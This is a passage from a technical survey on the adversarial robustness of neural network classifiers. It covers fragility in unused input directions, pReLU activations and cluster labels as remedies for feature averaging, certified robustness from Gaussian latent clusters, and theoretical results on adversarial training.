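If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.35, in any dimension and after any amount of training.

A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the label flips, so they also constructed a perturbation. It adds the perpendicular components of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracts those of all neurons with positive ones. Each component has a squared length of about $\ell/d$, while its overlap with all the others combined is only about $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$. If $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, each neuron therefore responds mainly to its own component of the perturbation. The weighted sums rise in neurons with negative output weights and fall in those with positive ones, which lowers the network's output. For a point with a negative label, reversing the sign of the perturbation raises the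 output instead.

The perturbation's length is at most

$$8\sqrt2\;|\Phi(x)|\;\frac{m}{a'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $a'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current label. If these are a quarter of all neurons and half the dimensions are unused, the bound is 64 times the size of the output. For training examples on the margin, the output itself stays small, because the loss flattens exponentially as the scores grow. Within a number of steps polynomial in $d$, it reaches at most a power of $\ln d$. The perturbation is then far shorter than $\sqrt d$ in high enough dimensions.

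This result does not assume clustered data or limit the number of examples. Unlike the theorems about KKT points, it restricts the width, because the number of unused dimensions $\ell$ must be at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$. In 10,000 dimensions, a network with only ten neurons needs about 4,000 unused dimensions.

The remedy is also simpler than for feature averaging. Melamed and colleagues showed that smaller starting weights make the network more robust in the perpendicular directions, because the components left over from the start are smaller. A large enough $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the loss, has a similar effect because it shrinks all components, including those that training on the data never changes.

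But small starting weights do not solve the whole problem. Li and colleagues also assume them in their theorem, and the network still becomes fragile along the signed sum of the cluster centres. That direction lies in the span of the data, where training itself sets the weights.

It is uncertain how much this second mechanism matters for real images. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, and 216 directions account for 95%. For handwritten digits, which have 784 dimensions, the numbers are 86 and 153. The data therefore lies close to a small subspace but not exactly in it. The remaining 5% of the variance lets gradient descent change the weights in the other directions too, at least slightly, and the theorem does not cover that case.

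## The view that standard training suffices when the network or the labels fit the data

Feature averaging depends on two design choices. One is the ReLU activation, with which every example that activates a neuron pulls on its direction with the same strength. The other is labeling examples by class but not by cluster. Min and Vidal changed the activation, Li and colleagues changed the labels, and both found that standard training then leads to a robust network on clustered data. On this view, the failure comes from combining the ReLU with class-only labels, not from gradient descent itself.

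### An activation function that penalises large angles

Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, or *pReLU* (a different function from the "parametric ReLU", which has the same abbreviation). Their network has no biases and computes

$$f_p(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\sigma(w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}} .$$

Here $p\ge1$ is a power that the designer picks, whereas earlier $p$ was the overlap between cluster centres. Setting $p=1$ gives an ordinary ReLU network. Inputs and centres have length 1 in this formula and the next few.

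For an input of length 1, $w\cdot x=\|w\|\cos(w,x)$, and an active neuron outputs

$$\frac{\sigma(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}=\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\cos^{p-1}(w,x).$$

This is the ReLU's output times an extra cosine factor. A neuron that points along the average of 12 perpendicular centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{12}\approx0.29$ with each of them, so at $p=3$ the factor reduces its output at each centre to a twelfth of the ReLU's. A neuron that points at a single centre keeps its full output there.

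The factor also changes which network has the shortest weight vector. Suppose one class has $N$ perpendicular clusters without noise, and every centre must get a score of 1. One shared neuron needs $|v|\|w\|=N^{p/2}$, while $N$ separate neurons need $|v|\|w\|=1$ each. When the two layers are balanced, the squared length of the weight vector is $2N^{p/2}$ with the shared neuron and $2N$ with separate neurons. For 12 clusters, the squared length with separate neurons is 24, and with the shared neuron it is 6.9 at $p=1$, 24 at $p=2$ and 83 at $p=3$.

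No other arrangement beats separate neurons once $p\ge2$. The squared cosines between a neuron and the $N$ perpendicular centres add up to at most 1, and so do the $p$-th powers of the cosines. One neuron can therefore add at most $|v|\|w\|$ to the sum of the $N$ scores, which has to reach $N$. So for $p>2$ the network with the largest parameter-space margin gives each cluster its own neurons, which is called *feature decoupling*. The averaging network is still a KKT point, so knowing that training ends at a KKT point would not rule it out. Which network training reaches depends on the path it takes.

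### The two classifiers compared

Min and Vidal compared the averaging network with the decoupled classifier

$$F_p(x)=\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}\sigma(\mu_q\cdot x)^p-\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}\sigma(\mu_q\cdot x)^p .$$

In high enough dimensions, both the averaging network and $F_p$ label new examples correctly with high probability. The critical radius of $F_p$ with $p\ge2$ is $\sqrt2/2$, or $\sqrt{d/2}$ on the usual scale. It does not depend on the number of clusters $k$, whereas the averaging network's radius of $1/\sqrt k$, or $\sqrt{d/k}$ on the usual scale, shrinks as clusters are added.

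This radius is easy to derive for an example exactly at a positive centre. An attacker lowers the example's overlap with that centre from 1 to $1-a$ and raises its overlaps with the negative centres from 0 to $b_1,b_2,\dots$ The label flips when $\sum b_i^p\ge(1-a)^p$. For $p\ge2$ the sum is at most $B^p$, where $B^2=\sum b_i^2$, so the attacker needs $B\ge1-a$. The perturbation then has a squared length of at least $a^2+(1-a)^2\ge\tfrac12$, and spreading the attack over many negative clusters does not reduce this minimum.

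At $p=1$ spreading does help, even if every neuron points at a single centre. The table gives the shortest perturbation that can flip a label for 12 positive and 8 negative clusters, again without noise.

| Classifier | Centres of length 1 | 2,000 dimensions, usual scale |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging network | 0.22 | 10.0 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, no biases | 0.28 | 12.4 |
| $F_p$ with $p\ge2$ | 0.71 | 31.6 |

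The middle row is a version of network B, which is fragile even though its neurons are decoupled. The power in $F_p$ makes small overlaps negligible, as the biases do in network A.

### The largest radius any classifier can have

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that no classifier can be robust to attacks of radius $\sqrt{d/2}$ on this data. (A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, here the cluster model with perpendicular centres.) At that radius, an attacker can defeat any classifier on a share of examples at least as large as the share in the class with fewer clusters, which is 40% with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters.

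This is because adding the same noise vector to a positive centre and a negative one gives two examples that are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, with a midpoint $\sqrt{d/2}$ from each. The classifier's label for that midpoint must be wrong for one of the two examples. The labels of all such midpoints form a grid, with a row for each positive cluster and a column for each negative one. If every row contains a $-1$, the attacker can cause an error on the example from every positive cluster. Otherwise some row contains only $+1$, so every column contains a $+1$, and the attacker can do the same for every negative cluster.

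One classifier comes close to the ceiling without any special defence. The Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on unperturbed examples, takes the sign of

$$\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}e^{\mu_q\cdot x/\nu^2}-\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}e^{\mu_q\cdot x/\nu^2},$$

where the centres have length $\sqrt d$ again and $\nu$ is the noise level of the cluster model. The largest exponential nearly always swamps the rest, so the Bayes classifier in effect gives each input the label of its nearest cluster centre. For 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions with $\nu=0.1$, Min and Vidal's bound implies that it withstands perturbations of length 30.3 on at least 99.9% of new examples. The ceiling is 31.6. On this data, accuracy and robustness do not conflict at all.

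### How gradient flow finds the decoupled network

A network has to find the cluster centres needed to write down the Bayes classifier from examples labelled only by class. Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow on a pReLU network with $p>2$ finds them when the noise is small. After a finite time, the network's output differs from $F_p$ by at most order $\nu^2$ at every input of length 1, up to logarithmic factors. For almost every new example, the network's robust radius falls short of the ceiling by at most order $\nu^{2/p}\sqrt d$.

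The proof follows training through two phases. In the *alignment phase* the weights are still tiny, so the network's output is close to zero and the neurons turn much faster than they grow. Each training example pulls on a neuron with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. Take two perpendicular positive centres without noise, and a positive neuron in their plane at an angle $\varphi$ from the first. Up to a constant factor, the angle changes at the rate

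$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=\sin^{p-1}\!\varphi\,\cos\varphi-\cos^{p-1}\!\varphi\,\sin\varphi .$$

At $p=1$ the right-hand side is $\cos\varphi-\sin\varphi$, which turns the neuron towards $45°$, the average of the two centres. At $p=2$ it is zero and the neuron stays where it is. At $p=3$ it is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi(\sin\varphi-\cos\varphi)$, which turns the neuron towards whichever centre is nearer. The direction of turning therefore reverses at $p=2$, the same power at which the length comparison reverses.

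In the *convergence phase*, the neurons keep their directions and grow. Let $S$ be the total squared length of the hidden weights that point at one cluster. If the two layers start balanced, they stay balanced, and $S$ also equals the size of the network's output at that cluster's centre. $S$ roughly follows $dS/dt=S(1-S)$, so it rises from near 0 and levels off at 1.

This equation is for the squared loss $\frac12(y-f_p(x))^2$, which is zero when the output equals the label. The alignment phase works the same way for the logistic and exponential losses. For the exponential loss, the growth equation becomes $dS/dt=Se^{-S}$, which has no convenient solution, and Min and Vidal do not resolve that case.

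The theorem also assumes that the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and equal in length, and that every cluster supplies the same number of training examples. The starting weights must be of order $\nu^{8k}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is around $10^{-160}$ for 20 clusters and $\nu=0.1$. The argument that a network close to $F_p$ is robust is also loose, since at $p=3$ it guarantees a positive radius only if the trained network is within about 0.0055 of $F_p$.

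The most questionable condition is that, at the start of training, every cluster has at least one neuron of its own class whose direction is closer to it than to any other cluster of that class, by a gap that does not shrink as $d$ grows. Random starting weights do not satisfy this. In 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random neuron and any given centre is typically about 0.02, so the neuron is barely closer to one centre than to the others, and noise in the sampled examples can determine which way it turns. The proof therefore does not cover the stage in which neurons and clusters pair up.

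Simulations suggest that the gap is in the proof, not the method. Min and Vidal trained a pReLU network with $p=3$ on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, once from random weights and once after nudging each neuron slightly towards a centre. Both runs converged to $F_p$, though the one from random weights took longer to align.

### Twelve positive and eight negative clusters

Arbitrary changes to the network do not help. Min and Vidal used stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) to train several models on 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons, a depth-4 network, a network with the smooth activation function tanh, and a linear classifier were all far less robust than the Bayes classifier. The pReLU network with $p=3$ was nearly as robust as the Bayes classifier.

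Two further runs narrow down the cause. In the first, Min and Vidal dropped the division by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$ and used the plain cube of the ReLU. The two kinds of network can represent exactly the same functions, since the output weights can absorb the missing factor, yet training with the plain cube produced a fragile classifier. The fragility therefore came from what training learned, not from a limit on what the network could represent.

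The length of the weight vector may explain this. With the plain cube, the output grows with the fourth power of the weights instead of the square, so sharing a neuron again requires a shorter weight vector. Twelve separate neurons need a squared length about 1.9 times that of one shared neuron.

The second run used large starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01. The pReLU network failed too, so the right activation function is not enough without the right starting scale. This fits the finding of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi that large starting weights leave a network sensitive in directions in which the data doesn't vary.

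In 2024, Min and Vidal also tested pReLU networks on real images, under conditions their theory does not cover. They trained networks with 500 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, so each digit corresponds to a cluster. Networks with higher powers were more robust and slightly more accurate on unperturbed digits. But the neurons did not align with single digits, so strict decoupling cannot explain the gain. The hidden layer's outputs did spread over more directions, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this caused the gain.

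In a second test they merged the 256 categories of Caltech256, a set of photographs, into ten groups of unrelated categories. A network already trained on other photographs turned each image into a list of features, and a pReLU network learned the ten groups from those features. Accuracy and robustness again rose with $p$. The power $p$ cannot grow indefinitely, because a very high power reduces almost every output, and with it the gradient, to nearly zero.

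### Labels that name the cluster

Li and colleagues kept the ReLU and changed the labels. Their network has $k$ outputs, one for each cluster. Each output $f_q(x)$ is the average of a few ReLU neurons without biases, and training uses the cluster number as the label. The softmax function then turns the outputs into probabilities,

$$\pi_q(x)=\frac{e^{f_q(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}},$$

and the class label is positive if the positive clusters have more total probability than the negative ones.

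At the first step of training with cluster labels, every probability is about $1/k$. The loss therefore pulls the neurons of output $q$ towards the examples of cluster $q$ with a strength of $1-1/k$ and pushes them away from all other examples with a strength of $1/k$. For ten clusters, these strengths are 0.9 and 0.1. With class labels, the loss would pull the neurons just as strongly towards the other clusters of the same class as towards cluster $q$.

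Li and colleagues proved that, under the conditions of their feature-averaging theorem and with longer training, every neuron of output $q$ ends up close to $g\mu_q/d$, where $g$ is a number of at least order $\ln k$. The class label is then essentially the sign of

$$\sum_{q:\,y_q=1}e^{g\,\mu_q\cdot x/d}-\sum_{q:\,y_q=-1}e^{g\,\mu_q\cdot x/d},$$

which is the Bayes classifier's formula with $g/d$ in place of $1/\nu^2$. (Where an overlap is negative, the ReLU replaces it with zero.) The size of $g$ matters because each of the other clusters still contributes about $e^0=1$, and the right cluster's $e^g$ has to outweigh up to $k$ of them.

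The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ on almost every new example, which Li and colleagues call optimal, meaning up to a constant factor. Their proof guarantees a radius of $\sqrt d/10$, about a seventh of the ceiling. This exceeds the averaging network's $\sqrt{d/k}$ only when there are more than 100 clusters, although the true radius is probably much larger than the guaranteed one.

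Cluster labels do not force this outcome. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which output $q$ has a single neuron with the weights

$$\mu_q+\sum_{r:\,y_r=y_q}\mu_r ,$$

so that its own centre counts twice and every other centre of its class counts once. At an example from cluster $q$, output $q$ is about $2d$, the other outputs of the same class are about $d$, and those of the opposite class are near zero. The network names the right cluster almost every time, and its training loss is exponentially small in $d$. But it is still sensitive to all the centres together. With equally many clusters in each class, a perturbation of length about $2\sqrt{d/k}$ along the signed sum of the centres is enough to flip the class label. Both networks fit the cluster labels, and gradient descent goes to the robust one. Here the implicit bias of gradient descent favours robustness.

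### Ten classes against two

When Li and colleagues repeated their ten-cluster simulation with cluster labels, each neuron was now strongly aligned with one cluster centre and hardly at all with the other nine. They saw the same pattern in their CIFAR-10 experiment when they used all ten labels.

To compare robustness, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on two-class problems, once with two labels and once with the original ten. The networks had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, or five merged CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. To get a two-class answer from the ten-class network, they added its outputs for the five positive classes and subtracted those for the five negative classes. The ten-class network kept the higher robust accuracy as the perturbations grew larger, on digits, on CIFAR-10 and on the simulated clusters. Li and colleagues conclude that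 more detailed labels make models more robust.

Li and colleagues' simulation probably understates the benefit of training on cluster labels, because it adds up raw outputs and so leaves out the softmax that keeps small overlaps from accumulating. Without noise, a perfectly decoupled network with five clusters in each class would withstand perturbations of length 22.6 in 3,072 dimensions, compared with 17.5 for the averaging network and an upper limit of 39.2. Even so, the network trained on cluster labels was slightly more robust in the simulation than an adversarially trained one.

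On real images, the comparison shows that ten labels are better than two, but not that ten are enough. The digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 had all ten labels and were still fragile. If the theory applies to such networks, each digit must consist of many finer clusters that the ten labels do not distinguish. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels for the parts of an object made image classifiers more robust, which is consistent with this explanation.

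### The designer has to know the structure

Both remedies depend on knowing the structure of the data. The pReLU suits clusters that are nearly perpendicular, and labelling the data by cluster requires knowing the clusters. Anyone who knows the centres could write down the nearest-cluster rule without training a network. For photographs, nobody knows what the clusters are in pixel space, or whether there are any.

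A reply from 2026 is to look for the clusters inside a network that already exists. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers $z$, its latent representation. They fit one Gaussian to the latent representations of each class $i$, with mean $\mu_i$, covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ and class frequency $\pi_i$. A new image gets the label of the class with the highest score

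$$-(z-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)-\log\det\Sigma_i+2\log\pi_i .$$

This is the nearest-cluster rule for clusters that may be stretched or differ in size. Statisticians have long called it quadratic discriminant analysis.

Because the scores are quadratic functions, a robust radius follows from a short calculation. Let $m$ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up at $z$. Let $2c$ be the steepest slope of the top class's lead over any other class, and let $\kappa\ge0$ bound how far the curvature can speed up the fall of that lead. A change of length $r$ in $z$ then lowers the lead by at most $2cr+\kappa r^2$, so the label cannot change while

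$$r\ \le\ \frac{m}{c+\sqrt{c^2+\kappa m}} .$$

For round clusters of equal size, $\kappa$ is zero, and at a cluster's centre the formula gives half the distance to the nearest other centre, which is the upper bound given earlier. Emmanouilidis and colleagues divide the formula's result by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image to get a radius for the image itself.

Pretrained encoders do not produce neat Gaussian clusters on their own, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues trained the latent space to have the geometry that the theory assumes. They froze FARE-4, a version of the image encoder CLIP, and added a few layers that output 128 numbers. They trained these layers on the class labels with a loss that makes each class a round cluster and moves different classes into nearly perpendicular subspaces.

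The table gives *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate covering perturbations of the given length. The last column shows the best result among the older methods in the comparison.

| Dataset | Perturbation length | Emmanouilidis and colleagues | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
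| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 31.1% | 42.2% |

The classifier is right on 90.1% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. The leading method on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes, first cleans each image with a diffusion model (a network that removes noise). It takes about 36 minutes per image, compared with 2.7 minutes for the latent clusters. The CIFAR-10 comparison includes no diffusion methods, so the lead there is less impressive than it looks. The radii are also small. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of nearly 30, so a perturbation of length 1.0 changes it by only 3% or 4%.

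Emmanouilidis and colleagues also proved that the clusters need only be approximately Gaussian. If the latent distribution differs from the fitted mixture by at most $\varepsilon$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, certified accuracy is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ lower than it would be on the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 could lower it by up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 by up to 100, which leaves no guarantee. They report that every class passes a statistical test of skewness and tail weight, which non-Gaussian distributions can also pass, but they do not report the divergence for their encoder.

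The Lipschitz constant is a weaker part of the argument than the assumption that the clusters are Gaussian. The certificate for a single image holds whether or not they are, because the formula describes the classifier and not the data. But the certificate needs a true upper bound on the encoder's steepness, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues use CLEVER, which extrapolates from the steepness at sampled points. If the encoder is steeper than this estimate somewhere between the samples, an image can have an adversarial perturbation within its certified radius.

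The encoder, FARE-4, also makes this a poor test of the view that standard training suffices. Much of FARE-4's smoothness comes from adversarial fine-tuning, in which its developers trained CLIP to keep its output steady on perturbed images.

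## The view that robustness must be trained for: adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the loss, but not the network or the labels, so that the network must correctly classify the worst perturbation of each training example. It is the source of much of FARE-4's smoothness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed training on perturbed examples in 2014. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and four co-authors stated the method as an optimisation problem, the form most later work uses.

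### The objective and the procedure

Fix a training radius $r$. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}\ \ell\big(y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging perturbation of each example for the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights. The sum is called the *robust loss*. For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a reasonable cost, so the usual procedure approximates it by projected gradient steps:

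1. Start each perturbation at zero, or at a random point in the ball of radius $r$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move the perturbation a small step in that direction.
3. If the perturbation is now longer than $r$, shrink it back to length $r$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed inputs, treating the perturbations as constants, and take one step of gradient descent.

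With 20 repetitions, one update of the weights takes about 21 times as much computation as in standard training. Step 5 holds the worst perturbation fixed, even though it depends on the weights. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this where the worst perturbation is unique, because the gradient of the maximum then equals the gradient at that perturbation.

### What now counts as a solution

In standard training, a total loss below $\ell(0)$ guarantees only that the network classifies every training example correctly. For any network, if the total robust loss is below $\ell(0)$, each example has a positive score even under its worst perturbation, so the robust radius is at least $r$ at every training example. If $r$ is a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$, reaching a robust loss this low is therefore the same as finding a network that is robust on the training set.

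In the example of 10,000 perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the averaging network has a robust radius of 1, and standard training can push its loss towards zero by lengthening its weights. At $r=25$, the worst perturbation lowers its score from 1 to about $-17.6$. Longer weights make that score even more negative, so they raise the robust loss, which adversarial training minimises, while lowering the ordinary loss. A variant of network A, with hidden weights $x_j/5{,}000$ and biases of $-0.5$, still has a score of at least 1 under every perturbation of length 25.

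For homogeneous networks, much of the earlier theory carries over, because scaling the weights changes the worst-case score by the same factor as the ordinary score. The margin problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i+\delta)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } \|\delta\|\le r .$$

In 2022 Bochen Lyu and Zhanxing Zhu proved that adversarial training with the common gradient-based attacks leads, in direction, to KKT points of a problem of this kind. Adversarial training still favors short weight vectors, but the constraints exclude the fragile networks. When its layers are balanced, the relative of network A has a squared length of about 10,008, compared with 2.83 for the averaging network, and nothing in standard training favors the longer weight vector.

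Like Lyu and Li's theorem, this result describes what happens once training has fitted all the examples, here the perturbed ones. It doesn't show that gradient descent reaches that point, and most proved results on whether it does are for linear classifiers or extremely wide networks.

### Linear classifiers: the same limit, reached much faster

For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation points directly toward the decision boundary and lowers the score by $r\|w\|$, so the robust loss of an example is $\ell(y\,w\cdot x-r\|w\|)$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest input-space margin that any linear classifier through the origin achieves on the data. The results below are for inputs of length at most 1.

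Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, give a short proof for the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms. It starts from $w=0$ and goes through the examples. Whenever one is misclassified or lies within $r$ of the boundary, it makes the update

$$w\ \leftarrow\ w+y\,x-r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

Let $w^*$ be the unit vector that achieves the margin $\gamma$. Each update raises $w\cdot w^*$ by at least $\gamma-r$, but raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $(1+r)^2$. After $T$ updates,

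$$T(\gamma-r)\ \le\ w\cdot w^*\ \le\ \|w\|\ \le\ \sqrt T\,(1+r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\le\left(\frac{1+r}{\gamma-r}\right)^2 .$$

When the updates stop, every example is at least $r$ from the boundary. For $\gamma=0.5$ and $r=0.4$, that takes at most 196 updates.

Charles, Wright and colleagues proved that adversarial training with gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches a margin of $r$ in a number of steps polynomial in $1/(\gamma-r)$ and the number of examples, while standard gradient descent can take exponentially long. Their example has a single training point $x=(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and training starts from a bad classifier, $w=(0,c)$. Standard training changes only the first coordinate of $w$, which grows like $\ln t$ after $t$ steps. The second coordinate, which doesn't affect the point's classification, stays at $c$. For $c=10$ and steps of size 1, standard training needs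 about 900 million steps to reach a margin of 0.9. Adversarial training at $r=0.9$ needs 13 steps, because each update also shrinks the second coordinate.

This result depends on the gradient steps. Suppose that, in each round, we instead add the newest perturbed examples to the training set and switch to an arbitrary classifier that fits all the examples so far. Charles, Wright and colleagues proved that this version may need a number of rounds exponential in the dimension, even for two training points. In high dimensions, exponentially many poor classifiers point in directions different enough that ruling out one leaves the others.

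Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied how fast the direction of $w$ approaches the direction with the largest margin. The part of $w$ perpendicular to that direction stays bounded, so the error in the angle is roughly that bound divided by the length of $w$. In standard training the length grows only like $\ln t$. Adversarial training subtracts $r\|w\|$ from every score, so $w$ must become much longer to achieve the same loss. If $r$ is below $\gamma$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$ in a run of $T$ steps, the length grows almost like $\sqrt T$. To get within 0.05 of the largest-margin direction, standard training needs on the order of $e^{20}$ steps, nearly 500 million, and adversarial training needs a few hundred, ignoring factors that depend on the dataset.

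But $\gamma$ is unknown in advance. If $r$ is larger than $\gamma$, no linear classifier can give every example a positive worst-case score. The robust loss then has a finite minimum. Li, Fang and colleagues showed that this is the minimum of the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of $w$.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 2s from 9s, using perturbations of length up to 2.8. Adversarial training lowered the loss on the unperturbed training digits faster than standard training did, but the advantage shrank as the networks became wider. The experiment measured training speed, so it provides little evidence about robustness.

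The linear theorems also don't answer the main question. Standard training of a linear classifier already converges to the most robust linear classifier, so adversarial training only gets there faster. When the inputs are perpendicular to each other, even the most robust linear classifier becomes fragile as the number of examples grows.

### Exact dynamics in high dimensions

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations that predict the whole learning curve of adversarial training as the dimension grows. The equations apply to models whose output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, and they describe training step by step, which polynomial bounds do not. Each step uses one new example drawn from one or two Gaussian clusters, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

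The clearest case is linear regression with the squared loss on one Gaussian cluster. Let $q$ be the length of the weight vector divided by the root mean squared error on unperturbed inputs. Adversarial training at radius $r$ then behaves much like standard training with two changes:

- The learning rate is multiplied by $1+0.8\,rq$.
- The loss gains a penalty on the squared length of the weights, with strength
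$$\lambda=\frac{r^2+0.8\,r/q}{1+0.8\,rq}.$$

(Here 0.8 approximates $\sqrt{2/\pi}$.) Early in training, when the error is large compared with the weights, the penalty dominates. As the error falls, the penalty weakens and the learning rate rises.

If $q$ converges, training ends at the solution of a regression with a fixed penalty $\lambda$. Along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance $\kappa$, the final weight is the true weight times $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, a direction of variance 10 keeps 95% of its weight and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 2%. Adversarial training therefore nearly removes the weight on directions in which the data varies little, because a small perturbation there can outweigh the signal.

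Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress to the robust optimum. In standard regression without noise, the error vanishes at the solution, and so do the updates. The robust error, by contrast, stays positive even at the optimum, so single examples keep changing the weights and the learning rate has to decrease. This may partly explain why adversarial training is so sensitive to the learning-rate schedule in practice, although the theorem covers only linear regression.

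### Very wide networks

The first convergence theorems for nonlinear networks assume that the network is extremely wide. If a network is wide enough, its output can change a lot while each weight barely moves, so the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime because training then resembles a classical kernel method, which uses a fixed set of features.

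Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used this to analyse a ReLU network with $H$ trained layers of width $m$. They fix the first and last layers and, after every step, project the weights back into a small region around their starting values, whose size they control by a number $R$. If the width is at least of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\epsilon^7},\ d^2\right\},$$

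then within about $R^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ steps training passes through a network whose average loss, under the attack used in training, is at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest robust loss in the region. With one trained layer, $R=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula asks for $10^{16}$ neurons and 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. To guarantee robustness at every one of $n$ examples, $\epsilon$ must be of order $1/n$, which multiplies the width by about $n^7$.

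This guarantee is useful only if the region contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues proved that it does when the network is wide enough, but in general their bound on the width grows exponentially with the input dimension. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) proved that, under assumptions they describe as natural, a ReLU network of polynomial width reaches a low robust training loss in polynomial time. The key step was to prove that ReLU networks close to their starting weights can approximate a step function, which jumps abruptly from one value to another. A robust classifier needs such jumps because it must stay constant around each example and change in between.

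The perpendicular inputs on which standard training fails are $\sqrt2$ apart when scaled to length 1, so balls of radius 0.5 around them do not overlap. Gao and colleagues assume only that balls with different labels stay apart, so their argument covers this case. A radius of 0.5 corresponds to $\sqrt d/2$ on the usual scale, so adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network can provably reach a radius of order $\sqrt d$ on the training set. But the width may have to be exponential in $d$, and the attack used in training must find the worst perturbation. A network with one neuron per example could be this robust, but no theorem discussed here shows that adversarial training finds such a network at close to that width.

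These theorems also do not give the corresponding result for the cluster model of Frei and colleagues, in which the network has to be robust on new examples. The evidence for that model comes from the ten-cluster simulation, in which adversarial training did almost as well as using cluster labels.

### What adversarial training removes

In the kernel regime, the hidden neurons hardly change during training, so the theory cannot explain how adversarial training alters what they detect. A second group of theorems describes how the neurons change as the network learns.

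Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied inputs that are sums of a few features from a large collection, plus noise, with labels that depend on which features are present. They proved that standard training gives a neuron one main feature plus small amounts of many others, which they call a dense mixture. The mixture barely changes the neuron's output on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose the features are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a neuron has weight 1 on its main feature and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. An input containing 20 of the other features, with random signs, typically changes the neuron's sum by about 0.045. But the 10,000 small weights together form a vector of length 1, so a perturbation along that vector changes the sum as much as an equally long perturbation along the main feature.

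Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the main feature in place, a process Allen-Zhu and Li named *feature purification*. They proved that the purified network resists every perturbation of a certain length, even if it was trained against only a simple gradient-based attack, and that the network from standard training does not. They also proved that linear classifiers and the neural tangent kernel of the same network cannot resist such perturbations, however they are trained. The wide-network theorems may therefore describe a kind of training that is poorly suited to robustness.

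Feature purification alone would not fix feature averaging, because a neuron that averages clusters has no main feature to purify. It gives equal weight to all the cluster centres of its class. Adversarial training would have to make one centre outweigh the others as well as remove small impurities, and the purification theorem does not show that it can.

In 2025 Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li proved a related result for data with two kinds of features that both predict the label. Robust features are strong but appear in few places in the input, while non-robust features are weak but appear in many. Standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, whose many small contributions add up quickly, and an attacker can reverse all of these features with a small perturbation. Adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features and strengthens the robust ones. Sabelli's equations give a similar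 result for regression, where directions with little variance lose their weight.

### When the attack in training misses the worst perturbation

Since a gradient-based attack may miss the worst perturbation, a low loss under the attack does not guarantee a low robust loss. Take a network with two inputs,

$$\Phi(x)=\sigma(x_1)-10\,\sigma(x_2-0.1),$$

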